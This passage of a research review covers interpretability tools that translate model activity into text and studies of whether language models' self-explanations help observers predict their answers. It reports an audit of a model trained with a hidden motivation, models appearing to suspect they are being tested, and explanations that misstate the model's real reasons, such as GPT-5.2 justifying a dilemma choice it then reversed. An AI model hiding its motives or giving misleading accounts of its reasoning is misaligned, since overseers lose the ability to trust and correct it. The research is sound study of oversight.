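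The training text is also broad but limited, and the descriptions contain errors. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring positions. A reader can catch an invented phrase by looking at the prompt, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

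Experiments can test some of those claims. In the rabbit example, the descriptions suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had identified, though imperfectly, something that affects the output.

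The tool also led researchers to an unexpected reason why an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken small cues as signs that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. These examples were evidence for the cause that did not depend on the descriptions.

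A more demanding test used a model with a hidden motivation, as in the audits described earlier, that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using the translator identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the data that had implanted it. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. The translator had learned only from general text, yet it was still somewhat useful on a model with unfamiliar habits. Most attempts failed, however, and Anthropic calls this a toy case.

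Results are harder to interpret when nobody knows the right answer. In the descriptions, Claude appeared to suspect a test on 26 percent of problems in one coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of conversations with real users. The figure for tests also fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic. The tool therefore responds to differences that should matter, but the exact percentages could be wrong. Even a meaningful description may not help people predict what a model will do. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that turn a model's activity into text or features did not improve predictions of how the model would respond to an edited prompt.

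The choice of data affects tools that list concepts too. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, averages how a model's activity influences its output over many positions in a sample of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. A new version groups similar activity, largely discards the groups that give poor readings, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe these findings as preliminary.

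Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team now chooses problems by their practical value for safety, a change it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Jack Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from what the models write.

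Lindsey argues that this problem makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A monitor that translates activity into text would have to catch rare misconduct, and the activity behind it may be unlike anything in the ordinary text the translator learned from.

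## Whether a language model's explanations help others predict it

People can also ask a language model to explain an answer, and it will nearly always give a fluent reason, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. Researchers call both self-explanations. The stated reason may not be the real one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to please users, invents details or has a bias.

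Researchers test whether a language model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. They usually can't check the explanation against the true cause of the model's behavior, because they don't know that cause.

### How the test works

The test is a counterfactual simulation with two observers. Both see a question, the model's answer, and an altered version of the question, then predict how the model will answer the altered version. Only one of them also sees the model's explanation of its original answer. If the explanation correctly describes what the model responds to, the observer who reads it should predict more accurately.

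*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses patient profiles in some of its tests. One describes a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and blood pressure, and chest pain that isn't typical of heart disease. Suppose a model answers that he doesn't have heart disease, and an observer must predict its answer for the same man in his sixties. Without an explanation, the observer has little reason to expect a different answer. If the model explained that the man's age made heart disease unlikely, the observer might predict that the answer will change. An explanation that mentioned only his cholesterol wouldn't give the observer that reason to predict a change.

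If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain from explanations is A(with) − A(without). Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = [A(with) − A(without)] / [1 − A(without)].

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30 percent. A negative normalised gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

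### Whether models can state a simple rule

Another approach is to have a model follow a known rule and then ask it to state the rule. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) does this with short strings of words and digits, labeled true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'".

Ordinary examples don't settle every detail of a rule like "contains 'lizard'", such as whether "LIZARD" counts. Sherburn and colleagues therefore also tested the models on strings with changes such as capital letters, misspellings and extra spaces. They accept that these tests can't rule out every alternative. For example, a model might follow the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice unless they tried the made-up word.

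The table shows the average results for the three rules that each model applied best. Guessing would score 50 percent in every column except the last.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |

Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with over 90 percent accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings. When they asked it to state the rule, it failed in all 200 cases. They trained it further on correct statements of other rules, but for seven of the ten rules it still never gave a correct statement.

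GPT-4's 72 percent is hard to interpret because the prompt contained labelled examples. A person can work out any of the rules from 16 examples, and GPT-4 may have inferred them the same way, without detecting anything about how it assigns labels. Both models are also long out of date, so GPT-3's failure mainly shows that a model can apply a rule without being able to state it.

### Evidence that explanations help

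Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For most of the datasets, the altered question described another real case from the same data that differed in at most two features. This avoided descriptions of patients who could not exist, which artificial edits can produce. Five language models acted as simulators and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of questions.

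The explanations improved the simulators' predictions for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so explanations from the best models removed about a third of the simulators' errors. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

These gains may understate how useful the explanations were, because Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If a model answers yes 60 percent of the time, an observer who knows this and predicts yes will still be wrong on 40 percent of runs.

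Some explanations were misleading. For about 6 to 9 percent of the pairs with larger models, and up to 15 percent with the smallest, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reader who trusted the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

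The wider results mostly don't suggest that models hide social bias, although this example might. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the altered case had a different level of education. Changes to sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the features most relevant to the task.

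An explanation could also help just by giving the simulator useful information about the task. To check this, Mayne and colleagues collected explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Each model's own explanations helped the simulator more, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

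### Results with people

All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. The researchers altered each question in seven ways, such as changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

When people saw explanations, their accuracy in predicting the model rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, so the explanations may have reassured people more than they helped them predict the model.

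The gain was largest, at 6 points, when the researchers added background facts to the question. Explanations made almost no difference for follow-up questions written by language models, where people's accuracy was close to guessing either way.

Participants' comments suggest why the effect was uneven. Explanations helped more when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question than when the question changed a condition they didn't cover. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say once a condition changed. Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

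Explanations helped the study's simulators far more than they helped people, raising the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. However, the simulators first had to decide whether the model's answer could be inferred, so part of their gain may have come from attempting predictions more often.

### Step-by-step reasoning and information about the task

In a follow-up study published in June 2026, Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about short passages. A simulator then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. The earlier study had found almost no difference between the two.

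Much of the gain in prediction came from information about the passage. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This fact practically settles the answer to a question about when the Eastern office was founded, whichever model is answering.

To test whether a model's reasoning contains information specific to that model, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Roughly three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning. The remaining quarter is some evidence that the reasoning also contains information specific to the model.

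The fluency of an explanation mattered little. Telling the simulator which sentence in the passage had most influenced the answer improved its predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote this kind of evidence as a more natural explanation, the improvement was only about 2 points.

### Explanations of unusual behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from models' explanations of their own surprising behaviours, which the researchers' agent had discovered. They tested Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five simulators predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

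They then trained each model on more than 20,000 explanations that an agent had written after running experiments on the model's behaviour. The trained models gave more specific explanations, naming causes and edits that would supposedly change the behaviour. These explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were worded confidently but often wrong. The strongest simulators could already predict well from the original response, so believing a false explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

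A plausible reason can mislead, as in one example from a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning. The model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to keep choosing the show often.

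An explanation can also be correct but too vague to help someone predict the model's errors. In the earlier case of the misread random-number function, the error rate was 87 percent with both of the names "max" and "min" present, 17 percent with only "min", and 7 percent with only "max". An observer who knew only that the names had misled the model might expect either one to cause the error. To predict the drop, the observer would have to know that the names cause most errors when they appear together.

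Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of special self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, because training may give an outside model information that an untrained one lacks, but it makes their interpretation less certain.

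### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient profile has only a few features, all named, so an explanation that mentions three of them covers a good share of the possible edits. In an ordinary prompt, any phrase, name or position in a list might matter, and the explanation may not mention the part that changes.

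The two studies also selected different kinds of behaviour. Mayne and colleagues included many ordinary decisions, where the obvious reason is often the real one. Karvonen and colleagues looked for responses that seemed strange, so obvious reasons were less likely to be right. Weak models can't fully explain the difference in results, because even a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters gave helpful explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study.

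Earlier research also found that results depend on the task. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied greatly with the model and the dataset. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to predict. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this training improved results by 35 points when the prompt contained a planted hint, but by only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

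These results suggest that self-explanations can help when the possible causes are few and clearly named. The evidence is much weaker for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations, where people would most want an explanation. To test this properly, researchers would need to give the same models and simulators both kinds of task.

### The case for replacing people with simulators

Most of this evidence comes from simulators because studies with people are slow and expensive. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals, a method for choosing which explanations are worth testing on people. They train a small model, called an agent, to do a task using the information people would receive. If the agent can't do the task with a certain kind of explanation, that explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

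They tried three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether the output rises when one feature increases, and detecting whether someone had filled in missing training data with an average value. The explanations came from methods such as LIME and SHAP rather than from the model itself. The table compares people with the agents that were trained or tested with the most data. The human results for the first task come from Hase and Bansal's experiment, and the other two tasks had 20 people per group. A dash marks a combination with no human result.

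| Information provided | Output: agent | Output: people | Feature increase: agent | Feature increase: people | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 82% | 100% | 69% | 76% | 48% |
| Anchor | 94% | 76% | – | – | – | – |
| SHAP | – | – | 65% | 41% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | – | – | 64% | 46% | 100% | 64% |
| No explanation | 89% | 71% | 60% | 49% | 67% | 41% |

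When one explanation helped the agents much more than another, it also helped people more. LIME was clearly best for predicting the effect of a feature increase, while SHAP and the additive model were best for finding faulty data. Further runs with agents suggested that SHAP and the additive model were also promising for predicting a model's output, though Hase and Bansal had not tested either with people. People were often about 30 points less accurate than the agents, and small differences between explanations didn't carry over to them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to prepare for human studies, not to replace them.

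*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole test by having GPT-4 make the predictions. Its questions cover 12 safety-related topics, such as power-seeking and harmful requests, and have no objectively correct answers, so GPT-4 couldn't predict a model's answers just by working out the correct ones. GPT-4 saw ten examples of the model's behaviour, with or without explanations, and estimated the probability that the model would answer yes to a new question.

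If the true probability is y and the estimate is p, the error is

y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

None of four kinds of explanation, including the models' own, reliably helped GPT-4 predict the two language models. Its average error without explanations was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other, and with explanations it was between 0.08 and 0.10. For comparison, an estimate of 60 percent when the true probability is 80 percent gives an error of about 0.09.

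Mills and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They built an artificial model with a known formula and wrote explanations of it themselves. A vague description reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use helpful information, at least about a simple model. The two language models they studied were small and are now old, so newer models might explain themselves better.

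### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A simulator may do well by solving the task itself. In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested four simulators on tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, half of the model's answers were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would score 50 percent. On several datasets, simulators scored over 70 percent without seeing explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. To score that high, they had to match at least 40 percent of the model's errors, perhaps because the same cases were confusing for both.

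Adding explanations changed few predictions, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method described the model's concept of a dentist with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another used words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Simulators averaged 71.2 percent with both methods on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Researchers can try to prevent this by replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 0", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. The study included an explanation designed to give only the profession behind each label. It scored higher than every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the model decides.

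Subtracting the score without explanations solves only part of the problem. A simulator that ignores explanations will show no gain even from a good one. An explanation that helps the simulator solve the task will produce a gain even if it reveals nothing about the model. Several controls can help separate these cases:

- Include many of the model's errors, because a simulator that only solves the task will usually get these wrong.
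- Include an empty explanation that reveals the labels, and discount any method that can't beat it.
- Give the simulator another model's explanation, as Hong and Roth did, to measure how much of the gain comes from information about the task.
- Give the simulator an explanation known to be useful, as Mills and colleagues did, to check that it can benefit from one.
- Use several simulators and unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and report the size of the gain for each simulator.

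Instructions alone may not be enough to make a simulator predict a model accurately. The simulator prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* sensibly warns against assuming that the model will answer correctly, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the model generally lowered the simulator's score. That study's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of both instructions and explanations.

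### How closely simulators agree with people

Tests with simulators and tests with people sometimes lead to the same overall conclusion. Mills and colleagues had ten people make predictions for some of their questions, and no explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4 overall. Some explanations did help people predict a model's hiring decisions, but GPT-4 predicted these equally well without them. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost all the topics.

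Simulators and people can agree poorly on individual questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a simulator made the same yes-or-no prediction as people about 60 percent of the time, while random guesses would agree half the time. The simulators gained 15 to 30 points and people gained 2, so the simulator results alone would have led a researcher to greatly overestimate the gain for people.

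Researchers still use simulators in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) trains a model for this purpose and justifies the substitution with a positive correlation between simulators' scores and people's evaluations of how useful explanations are. This correlation is limited support if the evaluations are ratings, because Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings poorly predicted how much an explanation improved their accuracy.

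### Small edits and distribution shifts

Most of these studies made small edits or drew new questions from the same source. Only two deliberately tested a distribution shift.

| Study | Change to the input | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Mostly real cases with one or two different features | Small edit |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Reworded or related yes-or-no questions | Mostly small edits |
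| Hong and Roth | Another question about the same passage | New question, same source |
| Karvonen and colleagues | An edited name, phrase or instruction | Small edit |
| Mills and colleagues | New phrases in a familiar scenario | Mild distribution shift |
| Sherburn and colleagues | Kinds of alteration missing from the examples | Distribution shift |

Even for the last two, the shift is mostly relative to the examples in the prompt. Nobody checked whether the inputs were unlike the language models' original training data.

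A small edit can cause a distribution shift. Swapping two brackets turns `(())` into `())(`, which may be unlike anything in a network's training data. Suppose a model that follows the nesting rule explains that it accepted `(())` because the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Someone relying on this explanation would correctly predict the model's answer for every familiar string but not for `())(`. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured don't show whether explanations help people make predictions after this kind of shift, because most of the altered cases came from the same datasets as the originals.

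An explanation is also harder to use for predicting a model's answers when the new input is very different from the one explained. Mayne and colleagues describe a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will rate a pea and a dollar bill as equal in weight, an observer must also know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Without that information, the observer could predict wrongly even if the explanation perfectly describes how the model compares weights.
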